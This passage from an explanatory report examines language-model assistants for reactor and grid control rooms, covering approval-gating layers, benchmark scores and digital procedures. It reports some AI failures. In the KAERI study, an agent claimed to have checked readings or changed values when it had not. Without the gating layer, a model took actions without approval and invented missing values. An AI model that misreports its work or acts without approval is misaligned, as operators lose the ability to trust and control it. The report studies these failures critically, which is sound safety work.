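5. The model writes its answer with the label F1 in place of the number.
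6. The layer replaces F1 with the calculated value, and adds the name of the tool and the dates it used.

If the model writes a number itself in the last stage, the layer withholds the answer and shows the calculated summary instead. Each approval covers a single use of one tool with specific inputs and expires after five minutes. None of the nine tools can operate equipment on the real grid.

Mylonas and colleagues wrote 118 tasks, ranging from simple questions to missing data, failed services and deliberately difficult requests. They ran each task five times with Mistral-Nemo, a fairly small model. The model chose the right tool and inputs in 299 of the 310 runs that tested this (96.5%), and completed the whole task in 553 of all 590 runs (93.7%). In a separate comparison, four models each did every task three times, and none of the 1,416 runs broke a rule. Task success ranged from 89.8%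 to 94.1%. Mistral-Nemo did best, perhaps because Mylonas and colleagues had developed the system with it.

They also ran Mistral-Nemo with the same tools but without the layer. All 45 runs that needed approval went ahead without approval. Only 107 of 273 answers (39.2%) had numbers that the results supported, and the model made up values in all 30 runs with missing data. The layer prevented such failures but had little effect on tool choice. The model chose the right tool in 95.2% of cases without the layer and 96.8% in the matching runs with it.

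The 39.2% figure reflects the removal of several protections together. Without the layer, the model also received long raw results instead of short summaries and was told to write the numbers itself. When Mylonas and colleagues removed only the summaries and the final check on numbers, unsupported numbers reached the user in 9 of 132 runs, which is far fewer but still too many for a control room.

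A simple program without a language model could follow the four rules too. Mylonas and colleagues replaced the model with a router that chose tools by fixed rules, and it never broke any of the four. The language model was more flexible. It completed 92.5% of the ordinary requests, compared with 77.4% for the router, which failed every request that needed two tools in a row. The layer took only 12 to 16 milliseconds to run its checks before each tool ran, while the model took almost two seconds.

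### What no failures in 1,416 runs means

A perfect record doesn't prove that failures are impossible. Suppose that each run has the same probability *p* of following the rules. The probability that all 1,416 runs follow them is then *p*¹⁴¹⁶. To find the lowest plausible value of *p*, statisticians usually ask when a perfect record would have had only a 5% chance:

*p*¹⁴¹⁶ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/1416) ≈ 0.998

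Mylonas and colleagues report a lower bound of about 99.8% on the success rate, based on 1,416 runs without a failure. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same result, with an estimated upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.2% (3/1416). If the true failure rate were higher, a perfect record would have been unlikely.

The bound is weaker for rules that only some runs tested. Only 180 runs needed approval, so the lower bound is 98.35%, and the test alone can't rule out a rate of about one unapproved action in 60. For the numbers, which 796 runs tested, the bound is 99.62%. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but the 118 tasks contain only 87 different request texts, and each model repeated the tasks three times. As Mylonas and colleagues acknowledge, the bounds describe this set of tasks, not the daily work of a control room.

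A better reason to trust the approval rule is that ordinary code enforces it, and engineers can inspect that code in a way that they can't inspect a language model. Mylonas and colleagues suggest a formal mathematical proof of this software layer as a next step.

### What the rules cannot catch

In the 11 runs where Mistral-Nemo chose wrongly, every number was a genuine result. Five answers used a similar but incorrect data series, such as solar power instead of wind. Two had the wrong start date, three had the wrong hour, and one returned the wrong number of notifications. The rule about numbers can't catch these mistakes because it checks only where a number came from. Each answer names its data and time, so an operator who reads the labels could notice the mistake. Mylonas and colleagues plan to test whether operators do, and to have the system ask a question before answering when two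 data series are easy to confuse.

Approval has a similar limit. In three runs, the user asked for a simulation with two lines out of service, but the model proposed one with only one line out. The test software stood in for the operator and approved every proposal, so the system followed the approval rule but got approval for the wrong simulation. A real operator who read the proposal before approving it might have caught the mistake.

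The operator can also ask the wrong question. Someone worried about an overloaded line might ask for the voltages and get a correct list with nothing unusual in it. All four rules would hold, but the operator would not learn about the overload.

Explanations are even harder to check by rule, because the layer controls the numbers but not the model's other words. For example, the lower voltage limit on this grid is 0.95 of the normal value. If the calculated voltage were 0.951, the model could report it correctly but call it "comfortably within limits", and "comfortably" would mislead the operator.

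Finally, a calculated number is only as accurate as the twin that produced it. To simulate a given hour, the Greek system divides the measured total demand equally among 20 points on the grid. A big city uses much more power than a rural area, so the simulated flow on a particular line may be far from the real one. This simplification doesn't affect the test of the rules, but it would matter a great deal to an operator deciding whether that line could carry more power.

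### Simulated action

Some research prototypes go further and let the model propose control actions, which software tests on a simulated plant. AROMA-GPT is meant to supervise and control advanced nuclear reactors. Its developer, Ndum, had earlier connected language models to programs that simulate radiation and the flow of heat and fluids, according to Texas A&M Engineering. *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agent that helps operators with various tasks in a reactor simulator.

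In a more cautious version, the model only compares the plant with its digital twin. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a test loop where GPT-4o receives live temperatures, pressures and flows along with the twin's predictions. The model can then point out differences and describe what may happen next, while the operator keeps control.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) built the full cycle at Imperial College London, described in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*. One agent monitors the plant and another proposes an action. A digital twin simulates the action, and a checking agent compares the outcome with the plant's limits. If the action fails this check, the system sends the reasons back to the model and asks for a new proposal. After a fixed number of failures, it hands control to a simple backup controller or a human operator.

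They tried a version of this on two small laboratory heaters, with a fan blowing on one. The model had to keep the average temperature steady. The abstract describes its performance as similar to an ordinary PID controller's, but GPT-3.5's average error was about 35% larger on the real heaters and almost three times as large on the digital twin. In the physical test, the model also took 34 seconds on average to decide, and sometimes more than a minute. The heaters stayed on during that time, so the temperatures it was using were already out of date.

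The models made mistakes in physics, such as leaving out the heat that a heater loses to the air. In one comparison, the predicted temperature was 0.09 degrees too high after 3 seconds and 3.31 degrees too high after 30 seconds. Newer models would probably calculate better and answer faster, but a PID controller already controls a heater well, so a plant seems to have little reason to use a language model for it. Planning a recovery after a fault seems a more sensible use. In a separate test with abstract diagrams of plant states, GPT-4o always found a valid route back to normal operation within five corrections.

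A model trained for one narrow task can do better. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model to propose movements of a reactor's control rods. A physics simulator carried out each proposal and measured the resulting power. The power ended within 1% of the target in only 6% of runs when the model was trained on 1,000 examples, but in 92% of runs when it was trained on 100,000. With the larger training set, no run missed the target by more than 10%.

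These runs covered single movements in normal operation, without faulty sensors. After a real trip, the equipment may behave differently than it does in the simulator. At Columbia, for example, the feed pumps ran erratically under automatic control. A twin with healthy pumps would have predicted the wrong water level, and an action unsuitable for the real reactor could have passed the check.

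## How much do the models know about plants and grids?

A language model needs less engineering knowledge when it can search documents and run calculation programs, but it still needs enough to pick the right page or program and explain the result. Researchers have tested this knowledge with old licensing exams, textbook questions and questions from utility experts. Most of these tests cover general engineering, but operators usually ask about their own plant.

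### The reactor operator exam

Reactor operator candidates in the United States took the Generic Fundamentals Examination until the NRC ended it in 2022. It covered reactor physics, thermodynamics and components such as pumps and valves. Each exam had 50 questions with four options each, and the pass mark was 80%, with no rounding up. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, gave a language model all 14 exams from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, seven for pressurized water reactors and seven for boiling water reactors, the type at Columbia.

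The model is Gemma 4 31B, which Google lets anyone download. It has 31 billion parameters, the numbers that developers fit in training, and can run on one workstation. It is not one of the leading models of 2026. Hwang and colleagues chose a model of this size because many utilities can't send plant documents to another company's computers.

As downloaded, the model answered 51.94% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing, and passed none of the exam papers. Retrieval from the government handbooks that the NRC recommends to candidates raised the score to 64.56% at best, but the model still passed no papers.

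Hwang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further, on 3,577 questions from the NRC's public question banks, with step-by-step explanations by a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. The fine-tuned model scored 75.61% and passed four papers. With retrieval, it scored 79.77% and passed eight.

The NRC took 40 of the 50 questions on each paper straight from those banks, so the model could have memorised the answers. To prevent this, Hwang and colleagues removed every training question whose wording matched an exam question, but some reworded versions remained. When they left out 93 exam questions that resembled training questions, the score was 79.80% and the model passed nine papers, so near copies don't seem to explain the result.

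### Why 80% overall means passing about half the papers

A score of almost 80% sounds like a near pass on every paper. But suppose that a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others. On average it gets exactly 40 out of 50, which is the pass mark, and on many papers it falls just short. The chance of passing one paper is the sum of the chances of getting 40, 41 and so on up to 50 right:

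P(pass) = Σ C(50, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(50−*k*), for *k* = 40 to 50, ≈ 0.58

Here C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* questions are right. The same formula gives the chances for other levels of accuracy:

| Chance of answering a question correctly | Chance of passing a paper | Expected passes in 14 papers | Actual passes at about this accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 26% | 3.7 | 4 (fine-tuned, no retrieval) |
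| 80% | 58% | 8.2 | 8 (fine-tuned, with retrieval) |
| 85% | 88% | 12.3 | |
| 90% | 99% | 13.9 | |

The calculation fits the results well, although three of the exam papers had only 49 usable questions and were slightly harder to pass. The model would need to answer about 90% of the questions correctly to pass almost every time. Hwang and colleagues do not claim that it passes the exam, and point out that nobody would call a person who passed eight of 14 attempts reliably qualified.

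### Weak spots behind the average

The best version of the model scored 68% on the March 2015 boiling water paper, much lower than usual. The original model scored only slightly below its own average on that paper. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the training questions covered some of the paper's topics poorly, and warn that an assistant with such a gap would answer questions about it no less confidently.

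That explanation is plausible, but chance could also produce the result. If the true accuracy were 80% on all 14 papers, at least one score would be 68% or lower about a third of the time. All five fine-tuned versions scored between 64% and 72% on this paper, but they learned from the same questions, so their scores aren't independent.

Diagrams are a clearer weakness. About a fifth of the questions include a figure, such as a piping diagram. The fine-tuned model with retrieval answered 82.53% of the text-only questions correctly but only 68.38% of those with figures. Fine-tuning changed only the language part of the model, and the retrieval system supplied only text. An operator tracing a leak through a piping diagram would get no better help from the fine-tuned model than from the original.

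The original model scored far higher on questions with figures (71.32%) than on those without (47.24%). The two groups cover different topics, which may explain some of the gap, but such a low score on plain text is still strange. The model's overall score of 51.94% may therefore understate its knowledge. If so, part of the improvement came from learning how to answer exam questions rather than from learning about reactors.

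### Textbook questions

In *NuclearQAv2*, Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on 1,239 questions based on a nuclear engineering textbook. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which a utility could run on its own computers, had the best score, 79.2%. The company's GPT-5.4 scored 78.9%, GPT-5.2 scored 78.4%, and the older GPT-4o scored 72.5%.

These scores are a less reliable measure of the models' limits than they appear. For 750 of the questions, the answer is true or false (or yes or no), so a model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 80%. Four models scored between 79% and 80% on these questions, possibly because some of the reference answers are wrong or ambiguous. An older model, Llama 3 70B, wrote many of the questions. People screened them, but Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that using this model may have limited the questions' quality.

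One sample question asks how much natural uranium is needed to make enriched fuel containing 1 kg of uranium-235, and the expected answer is 200 kg. The amount depends on how much uranium-235 the enrichment plant leaves in its waste, which the question doesn't specify. Fuel enriched to 3% needs about 199 kg if the waste contains 0.25% uranium-235, but about 158 kg if it contains 0.1%. Answers must be within 15% of 200 kg to get credit, so a model that assumed the lower level and calculated correctly would get none. The model must also answer with only a number and no reasoning, which is a poor way to use a language model for a calculation.

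Newer models do much better on some engineering problems. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of general engineering calculations, ten of eleven models got more than 92% of the final answers right in geotechnical engineering, the study of soil and foundations. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 98.7%, and Gemma 4 26B, a close relative of the model that took the reactor exam, scored 95.3%. These problems don't test knowledge of reactors, but the scores make weak arithmetic a less likely reason for bad advice.

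### Grid questions without answer options

For the power industry, EPRI (2025) had 94 experts write more than 2,100 questions on 35 topics, using public sources. It gave them to the models as multiple choice, then as multiple choice with web search, and finally as open-ended questions with web search. EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025), a set of slides, gives the following scores, in which harder questions count for more:

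| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, with web search | Open-ended, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% |
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% |

Lucky guesses explain only part of the drop. If GPT-5 had been able to answer 67% of the questions unaided and had guessed the rest from four options, it would have scored about 75%, not 88%. The options probably also help a model pick out an answer it would not have produced by itself. Some of the drop may also come from strict grading, because open-ended answers are harder to mark.

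Operators don't normally choose from four options, so the last column is closer to their situation. EPRI's *How Accurate Are Today's Generative AI Models* (2025) concludes that multiple-choice scores overstate performance in practice. The reactor exam is also multiple choice, so 79.77% may overstate how well that model would answer an operator's questions.

EPRI reports that the top models scored 46 to 71% on expert-level questions. Behr (2025), in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge*, gives 63% for GPT-5 on the hardest open-ended questions and 46 to 59% for the others. It is unclear why the top figures differ, but even at 71%, more than a quarter of the answers were wrong.

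These models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. EPRI adds new models to *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*, which still lists lower accuracy on expert-level tasks among its main findings. An EPRI Journal article advises utilities to start with uses where mistakes are easy to detect and do little harm, and to have engineers review anything that affects safety. Microsoft Copilot wrote a draft of the article, and an EPRI expert checked it.

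### Knowledge of one facility

Details specific to one plant, such as the speed above which a certain pump vibrates, are mostly in the plant's logbooks and maintenance records, so an assistant has to look them up there.

Aydelott (2026), in *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation*, tested versions of an assistant used by staff at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility at Argonne built around a particle accelerator. The assistant searches logbooks, technical documents, chat messages, maintenance records and live control data. The evaluation measured the share of each answer's vital facts that the assistant recovered. A simple version that searched by keyword recovered 63.8%. The most elaborate version, which combined several kinds of search and could correct its own searches, recovered only 70.3%.

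Even the best version missed about three in ten vital facts. An operator might learn how to restart a pump, for example, but not that a colleague had reported a leaking seal the night before.

Finding the right document is easier than finding every important fact. Atomic Canyon reported that, in a 2024 test, its nuclear search model put the correct result in the top ten about 98% of the time and in the top five about 93%. That accuracy is useful for someone who will open the documents, but the test doesn't measure whether a summary of them is complete.

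According to Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025), Atomic Canyon planned to finish its benchmark suite with Idaho National Laboratory within six months and publish the data, scoring criteria and software. Outsiders could then check the test for bias. The six months ended in March 2026, and the suite does not appear to be public yet. It will use public nuclear documents, so even if an assistant scored well, a utility would still need to test it on the utility's own procedures.

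### Mistakes with live data

Operators may also ask an assistant to interpret current readings. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, researchers at Texas A&M tried this with GPT-4o, now an older model. Their stand-in for a reactor was a water loop with four electric heaters and a motorised rod that imitated a control rod. The loop was idle, and the operator wanted to raise the electricity demand to 1.89 kW. GPT-4o received the current readings and the digital twin's forecast for the higher power.

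GPT-4o copied the numbers correctly and repeated the temperature limits from its instructions, but it treated the forecast as how the loop should already have been running. The heaters were at 26.65 °C, which is normal for an idle loop, yet GPT-4o wrote that they were "not operating at the required power level". It also described the primary loop's temperatures as a sign of "insufficient heat generation". In a real control room, an operator might have searched for a fault that didn't exist.

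The researchers describe the answer more favourably, crediting GPT-4o with advising the operator to move the rod in steps of 5% and wait 30 seconds between steps. The published answer only recommends moving it gradually. They also report that GPT-4o caught faulty readings, such as negative flow rates, but give no count. The study shows that the connection works, but with one published scenario and no score, it doesn't show how often the advice is right. A newer model might well avoid the mistake about the idle loop.

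Some errors with grid data have little to do with knowledge of electricity. In examples from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, models invented categories of data or ignored instructions about the query language. A query in the wrong language will usually fail, and the user will notice. An invented category can be more dangerous. If a model searches for a type of alarm that doesn't exist and the database returns an empty list, the assistant may report that there are no alarms. Ordinary software can prevent this by checking each category name against the list of real ones before running the query, much as the Greek grid system checked tools and dates.

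### Is a licensing exam a fair standard?

The best argument for using the exam is that the NRC wrote the questions and set the pass mark for people, so neither the researchers nor a company selling an assistant designed the test. The question banks are public, so human candidates could practise on them too. The exam also covers knowledge that matters in an upset. For example, an assistant that didn't understand natural circulation, the flow of water without pumps, would have been a poor adviser to the Columbia crew.

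But the crew also needed to know things the exam doesn't cover, such as plant-specific rules, emergency operating procedures and technical specifications, which are the limits and conditions that a plant's licence places on its operation. Human candidates must also pass a written exam about their own plant and an operating test. Hwang and colleagues therefore limit their claims to general technical knowledge.

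An employer can also infer more from a person's exam score than from a model's. Someone who passes has usually learned the subject alongside practical training, and must then show in the operating test that they can use it. A language model can learn to answer the questions without any of that experience. A correct option gets full marks even if the model's reasoning is wrong, and an operator may act on that reasoning. The exam also doesn't measure whether the model is less confident when it is wrong.

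For these reasons, a fail is more informative than a pass. A company has good reason to reject an assistant that gets the fundamentals wrong, but a pass only justifies further testing. *ElecBench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a grid operator's job. Its 1,371 questions cover dispatch, monitoring and black start (restarting a grid after a blackout), but they are still written questions. The operating test is a better guide for the next step, because examiners could give an assistant a plant's own documents and run an upset in a simulator. If they simulated the Columbia trip, for example, they could see whether the assistant pointed out the erratic feed pumps before the water level fell below 13 inches.

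## How does an assistant fit with written operating procedures?

An assistant in a control room would advise a crew that already has written instructions. At Columbia, for example, the operators had a written procedure to follow after a trip. An assistant can help a crew find and follow such procedures, or it can write new steps that nobody has reviewed.

### Why operators work from written steps

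Procedures let engineers do the difficult thinking before an event, when they have time to calculate and disagree. A US utility bases its emergency procedures on an analysis of the accidents that could happen with its plant's design. Writers turn the analysis into steps, which crews try on a simulator before the plant approves them. Under the NRC's review plan, an applicant should submit its programme for developing these procedures at least three months before operators start formal training on them.

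Utilities can't freely change the procedures described in a plant's safety analysis, including the response times that the analysis assumes. Under Section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations (eCFR), a utility needs a licence amendment if a change would, for example, cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident or make a new type of accident possible. If the analysis assumes that operators open a certain valve within ten minutes, adding three sensible checks before that step could make them too slow.

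Normal procedures cover routine work such as starting up and changing power. An alarm-response procedure lists the checks and actions for one alarm. Abnormal procedures deal with limited upsets, such as the loss of a pump, and emergency operating procedures deal with serious ones. In Britain, EDF Energy also has a separate category of procedures for managing severe accidents.

Chemical plants also rely on procedures, but having them is not enough. An analysis of 32 incident reports from the process industries indicated that ineffective use of procedures contributed significantly to the incidents, according to Chemical Processing's *Properly Handle Abnormal Situations*.

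### The change after Three Mile Island

Nuclear plants used to have a separate emergency procedure for each kind of accident, such as a broken steam pipe or a loss of coolant, so the crew had to work out what had happened before they could choose a procedure.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost coolant. The crew didn't understand this was happening, which the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Policy Statement on Nuclear Power* (2026) attributes to poor training and poor displays. The instruments showed neither the valve's true position nor the amount of coolant left, and many alarms were too similar to tell apart. The operators thought the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

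Symptom-based procedures start from the readings instead. The crew checks whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether there is enough water over the core and whether heat is leaving it. If the water level is low, they add water, whatever the cause. In *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues write that all western countries with major nuclear programmes have recognised the benefits of this approach since 1979. Their plant, Point Lepreau in Canada, kept some procedures for specific events. Crews use one of these if they recognise the cause and a procedure for it exists. Otherwise, they work from the symptoms.

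An assistant that names a probable cause is less useful in an emergency than it sounds, because the crew can start without a diagnosis. It could even do harm. A crew at a plant like Point Lepreau might trust a wrong diagnosis and switch to the procedure for that event, which was the weakness of the old system. However, an early technical review, *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, raised the concern that quite different accidents can have symptoms in common. In such a case, a second opinion from the assistant could help, provided the crew kept following the steps while they considered it.

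### Following the steps and departing from them

In a typical US control room, one person reads a step aloud, another carries it out and reports the result, and the reader marks the step as done. This marking, called place-keeping, lets operators resume at the right point after an interruption. Many emergency procedures have two columns. The left one gives an action and the expected response. The right one, headed "response not obtained", gives the steps to take if that response does not occur, so the approved text already covers many failures of the first plan.

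Since 1983, the US regulation 10 CFR 50.54(x) has allowed a utility to take reasonable action outside its licence conditions or technical specifications in an emergency. The action must be "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety", and the rule applies only if no permitted action that would adequately protect the public is "immediately apparent". A licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve the departure first. The rule doesn't mention procedures, but technical specifications normally require a plant to implement its emergency procedures, so abandoning an emergency procedure can fall under the rule.

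The draft notice *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (NRC, 2008) explains that the decision to depart passes to more senior managers if they are available, even if they hold no operator's licence. *Facility licensee requirements* (eCFR) contains almost the same emergency rule for plants licensed under the newer Part 53.

An assistant can't give this approval, but it could affect the decision. A quick search might find a permitted action the crew had overlooked, which would make the departure unnecessary. It might also find one that only looks adequate, and the crew could lose several minutes trying it. The rule long predates such tools, and it is unclear whether an option found only by the assistant would count as "immediately apparent".

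### Procedures on a screen

Engineers began putting procedures on computers decades before today's language models. *Computer-Based Procedure Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2000) gave the NRC a technical basis for reviewing them. The agency's current general guidelines for control room displays are O'Hara and Fleger's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020). Idaho National Laboratory's *Requirements for Control Room Computer-Based Procedures* (2024) covers hybrid control rooms, which combine older panels with digital screens. In its guidance, the NRC also asks utilities to define the operators' roles in monitoring and using these systems. Those roles can change. When the Beznau plant in Switzerland moved its emergency procedures to a computer, its owner reorganised the control room crew's duties, according to NS Energy.

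Only one commercial nuclear plant in the United States uses digital procedures, according to *Digital Procedure Systems for Nuclear Reactors*, a July 2026 conference paper by Ulrich, Folk and colleagues. The paper has the placeholder "cite" where the reference for this claim should be. Ulrich and colleagues converted three paper procedures to digital form for a reactor test site at Idaho National Laboratory. A simple digital system displays the steps and keeps the operator's place. More advanced systems show live readings, use those readings to choose the next step, or include buttons that operate equipment.

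The conversion was harder than copying out text, because a digital procedure contains logic as well as text. If a programmer changed the condition that sends the operator from step 8 to step 12, the crew would act differently even though the text on the screen stayed the same. Ulrich and colleagues conclude that reviewers need a fixed version, such as a PDF, that shows both the text and the logic. They did not test whether operators perform better with the digital version.

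A language model that writes its own text is harder to review. Two operators who ask about the same step may get different wording, and reviewers can't approve a sentence in advance if the model writes it only when asked.

### Five uses, from search to advice

| Use | Does the operator still read approved text? | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right procedure | Yes | Opening the version for another reactor at the site |
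| Keeping the place | Yes, if the original step stays on the screen | Marking a step as done when nobody has done it |
| Paraphrasing a step | Only if the original appears next to the paraphrase | Changing a condition |
| Drafting a procedure for later approval | Yes, after people have reviewed and approved the draft | Leaving out a step that reviewers then miss |
| Proposing steps during an event | No, unless the steps come word for word from a procedure | Recommending an unsuitable action |

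Ordinary software can often find the right procedure without a language model, because emergency procedures have entry conditions, such as a water level below a fixed limit, that it can compare with instrument readings. A model is more useful when an operator asks in plain words what to do about lost cooling to the pump drives. The operator can then check the title, unit and revision number of the procedure it finds before starting.

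Language models have done place-keeping badly, even though it looks just as harmless. Researchers at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) gave an agent a procedure for lowering a simulated reactor's power to 90% and raising it again. Lee, Kim and Yu (2025), in *LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor*, report that the agent asked for confirmation before each step but occasionally reported checking a reading or changing a value when it hadn't. It did the work when the user repeated the instruction, but the user has to notice the omission to do that.

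In *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) at KAERI tested a longer procedure, a reactor trip and restart with 26 steps and 66 actions. They ran it 100 times with one GPT-4o agent and 100 times with three agents that divided up planning, approving and carrying out the actions. The completion rate was 66.12% with one agent and 78.46% with three. They define the rate as the percentage of successful runs, but 100 runs can't produce 66.12%, so it is probably the average share of the procedure completed per run.

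The single agent failed mainly because it lost track of requirements it had looked up earlier. With three agents, the approving agent stopped some bad plans, but the planner sometimes couldn't produce an acceptable one and the run stalled. Stalling is safer than taking a wrong action in a simulator test, but it is less safe while a water level is falling. A current model would probably do much better than GPT-4o, but a simple checklist program would keep track of all 26 steps every time, so it makes more sense to leave place-keeping to ordinary software.

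If an assistant paraphrases a procedure, the operator may stop reading the approved text, and the paraphrase may change its meaning. Procedure writers often give common verbs fixed meanings. "Check that the valve is closed" can mean only to look, while "ensure that the valve is closed" means to close it if it is open. A model might turn both into "make sure the valve is closed". A paraphrase can also change when a step applies. If a step applies when the water level "cannot be maintained above" a limit, operators can act as soon as they see that the level is going to fall below it. If the paraphrase says "if the level falls below the limit", they may wait until it does. Showing the original alongside the paraphrase would help, but the operator would then have two texts to read.

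Drafting carries more risk in principle, since the model writes a whole procedure, but reviewers have days or weeks to find the mistakes. In the National Reactor Innovation Center's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), experts judged a safety analysis chapter written with AI to be an acceptable technical first draft, though this is only indirect evidence about procedures. *Structured Digitization of Nuclear Power Plant Operating Procedures Using Large Language Models*, by Kim, Ulrich and colleagues, describes a narrower task that Idaho National Laboratory is also working on, in which the model converts an existing procedure into a structured digital form. Reviewers can compare the result with the original line by line, but a new procedure has no original, so a missing step is harder to find.

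When a model proposes steps during an event, the operator is the only reviewer and has little time. For instance, *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* credits GPT-4o with advice that included a pause when the rod reached 80%. If that number were in an approved procedure, an engineer could trace it to an analysis.

Giving the model the rules doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. The best evidence comes from computer security, where analysts also have mandatory steps and approvals. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) had models from two companies draft response plans for 200 real incidents at a financial-sector security centre. Adding the same policy text to the instructions moved the two models' results in opposite directions. An ordinary rule-checking program then removed 466 actions that broke the approval rules, without removing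 any tasks in the human analysts' plans. A similar program could check proposed steps in a control room, but only against written rules.

### The Korean reactor agent

Lee and colleagues at KAERI tested the two riskiest uses, drafting a procedure and handling an event, on a simulator of a small pressurized water reactor. They built an agent that combined plant documents, functions the model could call, and other modules.

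The event was an abnormal boron concentration. Boron dissolved in the cooling water absorbs neutrons, so operators add it to slow the chain reaction and dilute it to speed the reaction up. An unexpected change in concentration can therefore change the reactor's power. The agent handled the anomaly with a predictive module and the relevant documentation. In the second experiment, it wrote a new procedure modelled on a manual, with no further training. Lee and colleagues conclude that the agent can carry out commands and adapt operating parameters, and present it as an approach to automated reactor operation.

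The experiments tested whether the agent could do these two things in a simulator. The abstract gives no success rate and mentions no review of the new procedure by licensed operators. Resemblance to a manual is weak evidence that a procedure is sound. For example, a procedure for diluting boron could copy the layout and flow limits of one for adding it, although diluting too fast is the more dangerous mistake. Before a plant could use the new procedure, engineers would have to trace every limit to an analysis, and crews would have to try it on a simulator with added faults, such as a stuck valve.

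Later papers from the institute describe the agent's limits. *Development of an Autonomous Reactor Operation LLM Agent for Real-Time Detection* (Han, Yu and Kim, 2025) reports that the agent ran only when an operator queried it, so it couldn't raise an alert by itself. It did not separate planning from acting, did little checking afterwards and had no way to rank simultaneous problems. *Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lee and colleagues also warned about hallucination and the lack of formal verification methods for such agents.

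Han and colleagues built a successor that watches the readings, proposes a plan and waits for approval. They tested it on two simple problems, a control rod that was too low and power that was too high. It succeeded in all ten runs of each problem and never acted before approval. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, by the calculation used for the Greek grid system. The runs are also weak evidence of how it would handle other problems.

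In the design by Han and colleagues, plans that begin with an alert go through an approval step, but plans that begin with an operator's own command go straight to execution, so a mistyped power level might be executed without approval. They also describe an agent that rereads key signals after acting, but acknowledge that the prototype has no separate stage for rereading the signals and deciding whether the action worked.

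Kim, Baek and colleagues added checks, before any action, that the equipment is available and that the step is safe in the plant's current condition. If a step fails either check, the agent uses the operating manuals to replace it or add other steps. When the manuals contain nothing relevant, the language model writes the new step. The operator could then have a list that mixes approved steps with invented ones, although the screen marks the changes and gives the reasons.

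The safety check is partly fixed rules and partly another judgement by a language model, which might accept a bad step for the same reason the first model wrote it. Kim, Baek and colleagues ran three scenarios. One step passed both checks, one failed because of broken equipment and one failed because the plant was unstable. They did not try to get a dangerous step past both checks, which would be the more important test.

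### Events that no procedure covers

Nobody can write a specific procedure for an unforeseen event. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society argues that even fully automated plants will depend on people to diagnose such events and shut down safely. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that operators have little experience of rare faults and have to deal with them under time pressure, often during an alarm flood. An assistant could help by searching drawings and reports from other plants for an unusual way to get water to the core, and it might find one that a tired crew wouldn't think of.

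Existing procedures cover more than the events their writers imagined. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the symptom-based procedures for boiling water reactors apply to a wide range of events, including sequences that risk analysts consider very unlikely. A crew that can read the water level and has a working pump usually has approved steps to follow, even if it doesn't know the cause. An assistant would therefore fill a fairly small gap, consisting of the worst situations.

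An assistant may not work in a severe accident. When the tsunami cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, operators lost most of their instruments. Workers connected car batteries to get a few readings and used fire engines to pump water into the reactors. An assistant on the plant's own computers would have had no power at first, and then almost no data.

Published tests don't come close to reproducing the conditions of an unforeseen event. The planning test by Vyas and Mercangöz used randomly generated diagrams of 4 to 25 plant states. The diagrams showed every permitted move, so an ordinary route-finding program could also have passed. In an unforeseen event, the plant may be in a state that neither the diagram nor the digital twin includes.

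The risk is lower if the model's advice goes to the engineers who support the control room in an emergency. They can check it against the drawings, and perhaps on a simulator, before a senior operator has to decide whether to follow it. Some emergencies don't allow time for this review.

Researchers could also test part of this ability with an accident for which a plant already has an approved procedure, so they wouldn't need to invent an unforeseeable one. They could hide the procedure from the assistant and have experienced operators compare the assistant's steps with those in the procedure. As with the licensing exam, a fail would be more informative than a pass, because the model's training text may have included similar procedures.

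## Do operators perform better with an assistant?

Most of the tests described so far scored the software alone. A crew with an assistant may do better or worse than those scores suggest, because operators must read and judge its advice while they watch the plant. No published trial appears to have compared licensed reactor operators or grid dispatchers with and without a language model. The nearest evidence comes from students who ran a simulated chemical plant with another kind of AI, and from ten novices who guarded a simulated site with a language model. The students handled simple faults faster but gained little in an alarm flood. When the novices were busy, they missed more threats with the assistant than without it.

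### Measuring workload and awareness

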